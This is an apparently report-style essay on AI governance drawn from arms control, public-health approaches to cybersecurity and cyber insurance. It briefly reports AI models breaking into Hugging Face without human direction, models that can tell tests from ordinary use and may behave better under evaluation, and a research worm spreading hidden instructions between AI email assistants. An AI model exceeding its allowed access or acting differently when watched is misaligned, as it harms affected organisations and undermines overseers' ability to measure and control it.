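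An AI agreement might also need better inspectors than a missile treaty, because one hidden training run might put a country ahead, while one hidden missile adds little to an arsenal of thousands. If a state would lose 50 units by being caught, a 20 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating that gains it 10 units, but the chance must be 80 percent if cheating gains it 40.

### Chips in place of uranium

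Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under the proposal, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. So far, governments have put much more effort into restricting supply than into sharing benefits. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It did not negotiate these limits with China, which has reason to see them as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve an American advantage.

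Definitions were also a problem for the export rules. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reduced the data exchange speed and sold China the modified versions. The US government closed this gap a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the modified chips, called H800s. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates more slowly but has fast memory, so it runs already trained models well.

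American software companies had adapted to the 40-bit limit on encryption in much the same way. But officials had a better chance of correcting their mistake on chips, because chips, unlike software, can't be copied from a website, and nearly all advanced ones depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A tighter rule can still affect future supply.

Smuggling has weakened the controls but not defeated them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. The estimate's range is wide because nobody regularly checks where chips are a year after they are sold. Manufacturers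 know how many they sell, but there is no equivalent of the IAEA's closing stock.

The US government has also been inconsistent about the purpose of the controls. In the same month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, which made the restriction more like a tax.

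Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind despite the controls. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, though still some months behind the frontier. The controls probably account for part of this gap, since DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. But American companies also started earlier and spent more, so a gap would probably exist without the controls.

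### Counting operations

Legislators have instead tried to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes related laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reports. Such a threshold is convenient because developers can estimate the number before training starts, and small companies know they are exempt.

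A compute threshold is useful only if it picks out the dangerous models, and there is evidence that it often does not. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Most of the models that this leading developer released in 2026 therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Some may still exceed the lower European threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models that fall below it.

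Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. Around 1960, American intelligence similarly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles by a wide margin, until satellite photographs corrected the figure. Satellite photographs can't show how many operations a training run uses, so an agreement that limits operations would need records from inside the company.

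A rough calculation shows what a limit on operations means for inspectors who count chips:

chips needed = operations / (chip speed × share of speed achieved × time)

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers achieve 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A project of that size is hard to hide. But Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. A developer could then reach the same level of capability with far fewer chips:

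| When the model is trained | Operations | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |

After two years the model would also fall below the European threshold, and the chips would fit in a few ordinary server rooms. Smuggling makes the problem more immediate. 140,000 smuggled chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks if they were as fast as H100s and were all in one place, but in practice they belong to many different buyers.

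Kaplan's figures quickly started an argument on the forum LessWrong about treaties. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called them really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" means the strongest models could have used more. He guessed that training one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that recent improvements would make training three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶.

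Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is sound. A threshold that misses some frontier models can still cover the most capable one, and a treaty could lower the threshold on a schedule. But each reduction would extend the treaty to more laboratories and companies, including many that pose no particular danger.

Inspectors may do better to monitor a company's total computing than single training runs, because computing on the scale of a large AI company is hard to miss. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to experiments, other training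 and serving customers, most of which an inspector would miss by looking only for large single runs.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 missed the kind of event its supporters had in mind, whereas the rules on intrusion software had caught harmless research. In both cases, the drafters regulated a feature that was easy to specify instead of the danger itself.

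### Model weights

A trained model's weights are much harder to control than the chips that produced them. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control exports of weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its rule exempted weights that the developer had published. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to most countries, but not to post them online for everyone. The draft US rule on intrusion software had created the same contradiction ten years earlier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on weights in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

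A ban on publishing powerful weights would avoid that contradiction, but it would work only if every country with a capable developer adopted it. An American ban would leave Chinese models available to download, just as foreign encryption remained available in the 1990s. Any ban would also have to take effect before the weights were published, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The nuclear comparison does not help here, because a country that gives away plutonium has less of it, and the recipient cannot copy it.

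Unpublished weights are more like plutonium, since they sit on a limited number of guarded servers. Governments could require strong security for them and require developers to test a model before releasing it. These measures regulate a small number of organisations, so officials would not have to track copies of a file around the world.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments negotiated about AI more seriously in 2026 than before, though they mostly avoided limits on the technology. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

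The two governments used different terms for the technology. The US announcement calls it "super intelligence", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's State Council called it AI, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference matters little for a telephone line, but in a treaty that set limits, the two sides would have to agree on what the term covers.

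Some observers compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, modest measures of this kind transferred best from nuclear weapons to cyberspace, and AI may make the channel more useful. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident that no government had ordered. If American models broke into a Chinese company in the same way, both governments would want Washington to explain quickly that it was not an attack. In 2016, by contrast, the United States used its channel with Russia to warn it about something Russia was doing on purpose.

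Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to a December article by Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks contained that promise. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments had put it in writing.

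A promise about military decisions limits conduct, which has generally worked better in cyber policy than limiting tools. But such a promise is harder to verify than the 2015 US–China agreement on trade secrets. Private security companies could roughly check compliance with that agreement, whereas nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

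Diplomats working on autonomous weapons will face the same difficulty. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a nonbinding result, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Inspectors can count drones, but a software update may be enough to turn a drone that waits for a human order into one that chooses its own target. Violations of rules on how armed forces may use such weapons would at least leave evidence, such as attacks on civilians, that others could investigate.

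In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the end of the month. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

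Two of the signatories have since discussed what such a tool might measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each of N pieces of text that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

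A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Better models have lower losses. Companies would promise not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and discussing the measure's advantages and drawbacks. A limit on loss would solve the main problem with counting operations, because a better algorithm would bring a developer to the limit sooner instead of helping it stay below. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stop at the limit and keep making its model more capable by other means. Outsiders would also need access to the models and a common set of test text to compare companies' figures.

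Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring conduct, by tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing between uses. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures from inside the company. The evaluators could do what security companies did after 2015, with much better access. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a developer that wanted to conceal a project would not invite them in. Governments would have to monitor such a developer from outside, mainly by observing its chips, buildings and electricity use.

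## Public health as a model for cybersecurity and AI

Inspectors count chips to find a few large AI projects, but many cyberattacks depend on millions of ordinary computers whose owners mean no harm and often notice nothing wrong. People who wanted to protect the internet from these computers used public health as a model, which has long dealt with dangers that spread from one unsuspecting person to another.

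### Why an infected computer is other people's problem

The analogy likens malware that copies itself from machine to machine to an infectious disease, patches to vaccination, and strong passwords to hygiene. Quarantine means disconnecting an infected machine from the network, and surveillance means tracking infections across many machines. In *Contagion on the Internet*, the microbiologists Wassenaar and Blaser (2002) also argued that computer defences favour new variants of a virus, as immune systems do, until infection and defence reach an equilibrium.

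The most useful part of the mapping is the externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The owner of a hacked security camera may notice nothing while a botnet uses the camera to knock a hospital's website offline. The owner has a reason to clean the camera only if

h > c

but society as a whole gains from the clean-up if

h + e > c

If an infected camera does $1 of harm to its owner and $50 of harm to everyone else, and cleaning it costs $20, the owner leaves it alone, although cleaning it would save $31 overall.

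Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, because an outbreak shrinks once enough of the population is immune. Suppose each case of a disease would infect R₀ people if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects R₀ × (1 − v) people, which falls below one when v exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. For an R₀ of 5, that threshold is 80 percent. Patches can protect unpatched machines in the same way against a worm that searches the internet at random. But a hospital that an intruder has specifically targeted gains nothing from the patches on other people's computers.

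### Charney's quarantine

In March 2010, Scott Charney, who led Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme, suggested cutting infected computers off from the internet (Patrizio, 2010, *Microsoft Calls for Infected PC Quarantine*). That October in Berlin, he presented a fuller plan, under which a computer would need a health certificate to get full access. The certificate would show that the machine was properly configured, ran a firewall and antivirus software, and contained no known malware. Charney preferred voluntary action and market forces, but wanted governments to step in if those failed.

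*The Plan to Quarantine Infected Computers*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2010), argues that a quarantine works only if people can recognise the disease, the separation holds, only a minority needs isolating, and the benefits exceed the costs. The leper colony on Molokai worked because it was hard to leave, while some medieval quarantines failed because rats or mosquitoes carried the disease. Universities and companies had successfully quarantined computers on their own networks, but once quarantines covered the whole internet, Schneier expected malware authors to start breaking them. He also asked who would hear appeals, and he predicted that film and music companies would want to use the system against piracy. Even so, he thought public health was the right way to look at the problem.

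Other critics doubted the plan was practical. Route Fifty's *Can a public health approach cure the Internet?* pointed out that countries enforce health rules at their borders, which the internet largely lacks, and that criminals could imitate official health warnings to trick people into installing malware. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that people would lose access without adequate safeguards.

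In February 2011 Charney dropped his idea that internet providers should quarantine machines, citing privacy, safety and emergency calls, according to Dark Reading (2011). He conceded that "there are many flaws with that model", International Business Times reported. He told Claburn (2011), in *RSA*, that people increasingly saw internet access as a fundamental right. Under his new plan, users could choose to send a claim about their computer's health directly to a website. A bank, for example, could warn a customer whose antivirus software was out of date. Charney (2011) admitted that human viruses are not malicious, but argued that the existence of untreatable diseases is no reason to leave every disease untreated.

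The revision answered the main objections about civil liberties but did much less about the harm that infected devices do to third parties. A bank wants to protect its customers' accounts but has little reason to care whether their cameras are used to attack other people. Owners who were unwilling to clean up their machines could also decline to take part.

Later that year, in *Doctrine for Cybersecurity*, Mulligan and Schneider (2011) gave the public health approach a more general basis. They judged that earlier doctrines, including prevention, risk management and deterrence through accountability, had not proved effective. Their alternative, "public cybersecurity", treats security as a public good, which benefits even people who have not paid for it. A companion article, *A Doctrinal Thesis* (Schneider and Mulligan, 2011), gives the doctrine the goals of producing security and managing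 the insecurity that remains. Health officials similarly try to control disease without expecting to eliminate it.

The EastWest Institute's *The Internet Health Model for Cybersecurity*, written by experts and sponsored by Microsoft, makes a similar proposal. Organisations would monitor malware as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) monitors epidemics, and teach defensive habits as doctors teach hand-washing. The report acknowledges that computers have no natural immune system and that human viruses do not attack on purpose.

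### What national clean-up centres achieved

Several countries already had programmes to clean up infected computers. Charney named Japan's Cyber Clean Center as one of his models. Australia's internet industry adopted a voluntary code under which providers notified customers with compromised machines and told them where to get help. In Germany, an industry association opened a centre, Botfrei, in 2010, partly with government money. It identified infected computers, notified their owners through internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Botfrei reported that many people used its services and that malware rates in Germany fell, though they might have fallen anyway.

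*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared countries with and without such programmes, using data on Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had just released a patch, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009. Infected machines tried to contact 250 new web addresses a day, and the attackers could send them orders by registering just one of those addresses. A group of companies and researchers took over the addresses first and logged every machine that made contact, a technique called sinkholing. The attackers eventually abandoned the botnet, so the later counts of infected machines mainly reflect clean-up.

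Even with these logs, counting infections was difficult, because the logs recorded internet addresses rather than machines. Many German customers got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep the same one for months. A weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was, so Asghari and colleagues used hourly counts. They then described the decline in each of 62 countries with the formula

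bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here H is the number of infected machines at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, a fall of 37 percent a year, which halves the number of infections in about a year and a half. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Countries with national programmes did not clean up noticeably faster than the others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.54). Only a few countries had such programmes, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

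Other differences between countries mattered more. Software piracy and a country's general level of computer development together explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection rates, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Users of pirated copies often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their software. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests owners of infected machines were slower than average to upgrade.

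Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent Conficker data to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because nobody controlled the botnet any more, but the infected machines were still vulnerable to other attacks. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 percent of the addresses in a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker logs, although the overlap was only 6 percent when they compared the lists day by day. Finland had consistently low infection rates. Its providers, telecoms regulator and computer emergency team had worked together on clean-up since 2005, though we can't tell from one country whether that was the reason.

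### Testing a quarantine

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested quarantine for Mirai infections at a Dutch internet provider with several million customers. Mirai is malware that takes over cameras, video recorders and other household devices, often by using factory-set passwords. More than 87 percent of infected devices worldwide were on consumer broadband networks, so internet providers could reach most of the owners.

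From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned customers newly reported as infected to three groups. One group received an email with advice. Another received the same advice and went into a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 websites, including those of antivirus companies and banks. They could usually release themselves by describing on a form what they had done about the infection. The control group received no notice for 14 days. A customer counted as clean if the infection disappeared within 14 days and stayed out of the data for another 21.

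| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice (control) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Earlier quarantine, not randomised | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Provider's business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

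Email made no measurable difference. Among quarantined customers, 8 percent remained infected, compared with 26 percent of the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small. Of the 40 quarantined customers, 37 were clean, about seven more than there would have been at the control group's rate.

In interviews, only half of the email group remembered receiving the message. About 40 percent of quarantined customers told the provider that they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5 percent of the email group. Many of them misunderstood the problem, and roughly a third ran antivirus software on their computers, which cannot clean a camera. Most still got rid of the infection.

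The high clean-up rate in the control group was harder to explain. Mirai usually disappears when the owner restarts the device, but the device remains vulnerable. In the laboratory, six of seven cleaned devices were reinfected within an hour on average, and a router was reinfected in under two minutes. But only five of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group had another infection over the next five months. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for this difference.

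### Why quarantine could work where national programmes did not

The German and Australian programmes relied mainly on telling people about infections. At the Dutch provider, doing this only by email had no effect. Quarantine changed the owner's incentive by raising h, in the formula above, from almost nothing to the loss of a normal internet connection.

The provider still had little incentive to quarantine customers, because it paid for the quarantine and dealt with the complaints while most of the benefit went to others. In the earlier group, 18 of the 97 quarantined customers said they could not work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. A national centre can send a provider a list of infected customers, but this helps only if the provider acts on it. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable.

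The effect of quarantine also depends on how many infected customers it reaches. The provider acted on reports from Shadowserver, a nonprofit, which on a given day detected only about a tenth of the infected machines that the researchers could see by other means. If a provider quarantined one in ten infected customers and this raised the clean-up rate among them from 74 to 92 percent, the rate for the whole network would rise by less than two percentage points, which a study of national figures could easily miss.

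Finally, Conficker was harder to remove than Mirai. It survived a restart, disabled Windows updates and blocked access to security websites. Quarantine might therefore have worked less well against Conficker. Nobody has tested quarantine across a whole country.

### What cybersecurity still does not measure

Recent advocates of the public health model emphasize statistics more than quarantine. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, propose a national system in which the US government would set common definitions, collect data and coordinate responses to attacks. They note that American life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1900 and credit public health with about 25 of those years. In their view, cybersecurity cannot yet follow this example because it lacks defined populations, reliable measures of outcomes and an understanding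 of how threats spread.

A count of incidents means little without the size of the population it came from. Shostack's *Cybersecurity Public Health* cites a security company's report that 16 percent of its emergency cases in 2024 came from manufacturers. Manufacturers were doing well if they made up 32 percent of the company's customers and badly if they made up 8 percent, but the company did not publish their share. Researchers also have to choose whether to count devices, accounts, people or organisations, and the choice can change the result.

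Outcomes are hard to count because organisations define a "breach" differently and often fail to detect or report one. Dykstra and Yurcik observe that nobody knows how many breaches happened last year. CyberGreen (2024), the report of a workshop on cyber public health, compares spyware with tobacco smoke. Health researchers can ask people whether they smoke or live with a smoker, but a journalist may not know there is spyware on their phone.

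Knowing how malware spreads can lead to an effective remedy. Adam Shostack named a 2010 project at Microsoft after Broad Street in London, where the physician John Snow mapped deaths from an 1854 cholera outbreak and traced it to a single water pump. Local officials then removed the pump's handle. Shostack's project studied how malware reached computers, and its findings led Microsoft to distribute an update to AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program automatically from a USB drive. The update did not depend on millions of computer owners understanding a warning. In *Cyber Public Health workstream*, Shostack estimates from Microsoft's reports that the update led to about a million fewer infections a month, though other changes may have contributed.

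Dykstra and Yurcik also make an economic argument for government action: companies spend too little on security because much of the benefit goes to others. This is a good reason to expect the market to provide too little security, but it does not show that a particular public programme will work. National clean-up centres were meant to correct the same market failure, and they had no visible effect on Conficker. Dykstra and Yurcik's argument about experiments is more persuasive. Researchers can wipe and restart computers, so they can test remedies and measure the results faster than doctors can.

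### Pathogens do not plan

The biggest difference between the two fields is that attackers, unlike pathogens, plan. Influenza changes through mutation and selection, whereas the creators of the Conficker worm watched what defenders did and responded. After defenders began blocking the 250 addresses that infected machines contacted each day, the creators released a version that generated 50,000 a day and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. Attackers can also turn a protective measure into a route of infection, as Russia did in the NotPetya and SolarWinds attacks by hiding malware in software updates.

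However, planning by attackers does not explain why the national programmes failed to speed up the removal of Conficker. The worm's creators had lost control of the botnet by then, so it was almost as passive as a germ. The programmes lacked a precondition that public health can often assume, an organisation with both the power and the duty to act. A health department has a legal duty to control disease and can isolate people if necessary, whereas an internet provider could isolate a computer but usually had no duty to do so and little to gain from it.

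### Applying the model to AI

Public health ideas have entered AI policy partly under the name of societal resilience. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that dangerous AI becomes harder to restrict as more developers become able to build it. They therefore want society to get better at avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. This resembles the goal of managing the insecurity that remains.

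Other proposals concern surveillance. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to continuously measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. The AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm since 2020, and the OECD tracks incidents through news stories. A body modelled on the CDC would go further by writing standard case definitions, gathering data from companies and hospitals, investigating clusters of harm and testing remedies. Mandatory incident reports could supply part of its data.

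Such a body would first have to decide what its terms meant:

| Term | Possible meaning for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | A hidden instruction that hijacks an AI agent, or a harmful trait that a model acquires in training | A model can do harm while working as its maker intended |
| Population | Models, agents, accounts or people | One model may serve hundreds of millions of people |
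| Exposure | Hours of use, tasks completed, or decisions that AI made about a person | People may not know that AI was involved |

Researchers have demonstrated two forms of contagion between AI systems. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an experimental worm for AI email assistants. The worm was a message whose instructions made an assistant copy them into its own messages, which could then infect other people's assistants. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but generally only when both models started from the same base model. Dykstra and Yurcik find that cybersecurity lacks this kind of knowledge about transmission.

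Most harm from AI does not spread from one victim to the next. A flaw in a model that runs on a company's servers reaches all its users from a single source, much as cholera spread from the Broad Street pump. The company can fix the flaw for everyone at once or withdraw the model. No company has that control over an open-weight model, because people run their own copies. For harms that build up over months of use, studies of tobacco or air pollution may be better guides than studies of infection.

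Incident databases also don't count the population at risk, so they can't measure rates of harm. Suppose that reports of harm from AI agents rise from 100 a year to 200, while the number of tasks the agents perform rises from 10 million to 100 million. The rate of reported harm falls from 10 per million tasks to 2, but a database built from news stories would show only that reports had doubled. Its totals also depend on how interested journalists are in AI.

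AI companies could do better because they can count what happens on their own servers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people. The estimate had a defined population, a time period and a definition of a case. But OpenAI chose the definition and did the counting, and the figure does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse. To find that out, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, or test different ChatGPT responses in a randomised trial.

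Advocates of a public health model for AI are therefore only partly repeating the mistake made in cybersecurity. Their incident lists have the same gap as the security company's report, but a few developers already hold much of the missing data. A public statistics office could require comparable figures from each of them, which would be far easier than finding every vulnerable computer in the world, though it would still learn little about how people use open-weight models.

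The difference in planning may matter even more for AI, because both the system under surveillance and its user can plan. No human attacker directed OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves better during tests could cause a surveillance programme to understate the danger.

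AI companies also use an equivalent of quarantine when they suspend accounts that they catch misusing their models. Suspension meets some of Schneier's conditions, because only a small minority of users need it and the company controls access. It is less clear that suspension keeps those users separated, because they can open another account, switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model. The company may therefore record less misuse while the same person continues elsewhere. To measure the effect, companies would have to track banned users across one another's services, which would raise many of the privacy concerns that led Charney to revise his plan.

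## Insurance, product testing and accident investigation as models

Germany's clean-up centre could tell an internet provider which customers had infected computers, but it could not make the provider act. Ordinary safety regulation puts more pressure on companies. Insurers charge careless customers more, laboratories test products before they go on sale, and investigators publish the causes of plane crashes. Governments and companies have tried all three methods in computer security, and many people now want to apply them to AI.

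### Fire insurance and the hope of 2012

Building owners who install sprinklers usually pay less for fire insurance, which gives them a financial reason to take the precaution. In October 2012 the US government asked insurers, risk managers, engineers and academics how cyber insurance could encourage precautions in the same way. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) records one insurer's estimate that only about a quarter of companies had cyber insurance.

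*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that officials and companies expected a larger cyber insurance market to improve security. They expected insurers to learn from past claims which defences worked and to offer discounts to customers who used them. They also thought insurers could keep up with attackers because they updated policies every year, while a government might take many years to pass one regulation.

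Several people at the workshop doubted that fire was a good guide. Jason Averill, a government fire-safety engineer, explained that fire is largely a matter of physics, so old statistics help predict new fires. Arson accounted for only about 7 percent of American fires. An arsonist usually damaged one or two buildings, while cyberattacks are nearly all deliberate and can damage millions of machines. An insurer said the problem was "everyone trying to burn down your house". A social scientist added that fire insurers care only about having the data to price the risk, not about whether homes are safe.

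### Why premiums did not reward security

An insured company has a financial reason to buy a security measure that costs c only if

c < (1 − a) × r + d

When a measure reduces an insured company's expected yearly losses, the company saves only its own share of that reduction, plus any discount on its premium. Suppose a measure costs $50,000 and cuts expected losses by $100,000. An uninsured company would buy it. If an insurer pays 90 percent of losses and offers no discount, the measure saves the company only $10,000, so the company would not buy it. Economists call this effect moral hazard. The 2012 plan therefore depended on discounts.

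Insurers needed to know which measures worked in order to set discounts. One insurer at the workshop estimated that only about 5 percent of cyber incidents had become public. Insurers had good data only on thefts of personal information, because state laws required companies to disclose them. Coverage for these thefts was also the part of the market that had grown.

Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) while leaving some old accounts without it. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by a company's revenue and industry. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers often could not learn from their own claims, because the lawyers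 they hired to oversee an investigation sometimes kept its findings out of the records in case someone sued the customer.

Attackers also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. The increases suggest that insurers had been charging too little for a risk they did not understand.

Finally, one attack can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim each year, so it expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, their standard deviation is about 10, and the insurer will very rarely face more than 130. But if the claims of every pair of customers have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 100, and the insurer needs far more capital to be safe. Cyber insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding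 some of the largest risks.

### Was NotPetya an act of war?

The drug maker Merck challenged one of those exclusions in court. It had claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya under property policies that covered "all risks" but excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and its insurers refused to pay because Russia was responsible. In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled for Merck, observing that insurers knew states carried out cyberattacks but had not changed the wording to exclude them. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some connection to military action, which an attack through commercial accounting software did not have. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

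In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told its underwriters to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies, starting in March 2023. An insurer that wants to refuse a claim under such an exclusion has to show that a state was behind the attack, which makes attribution a commercial matter as well as a diplomatic one. The exclusions also leave companies without cover for the kind of catastrophe that officials had warned about most. The computer scientist Tyler Moore had told the 2012 workshop that insurance was extremely unlikely ever to cover a cyber Pearl Harbor.

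### The same forecast for AI

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused, but the governor vetoed it. Schwarcz and Wolff think such liability would do little for safety. Companies would buy insurance against it, and insurers would have the same difficulties as before. Few AI harms become public, insurers lack the expertise to inspect a model, and experts do not agree on which safeguards work. One faulty model could also harm thousands of insured companies at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count. For most other risks, they would rather governments required incident reports, tests and audits.

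Insurers have since avoided AI risks more than they have managed them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

The best reply comes from Cristian Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, revived the fire comparison and credited Benjamin Franklin's insurance scheme with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis. Trout makes a more careful case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He argues that cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor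 authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making that control standard.

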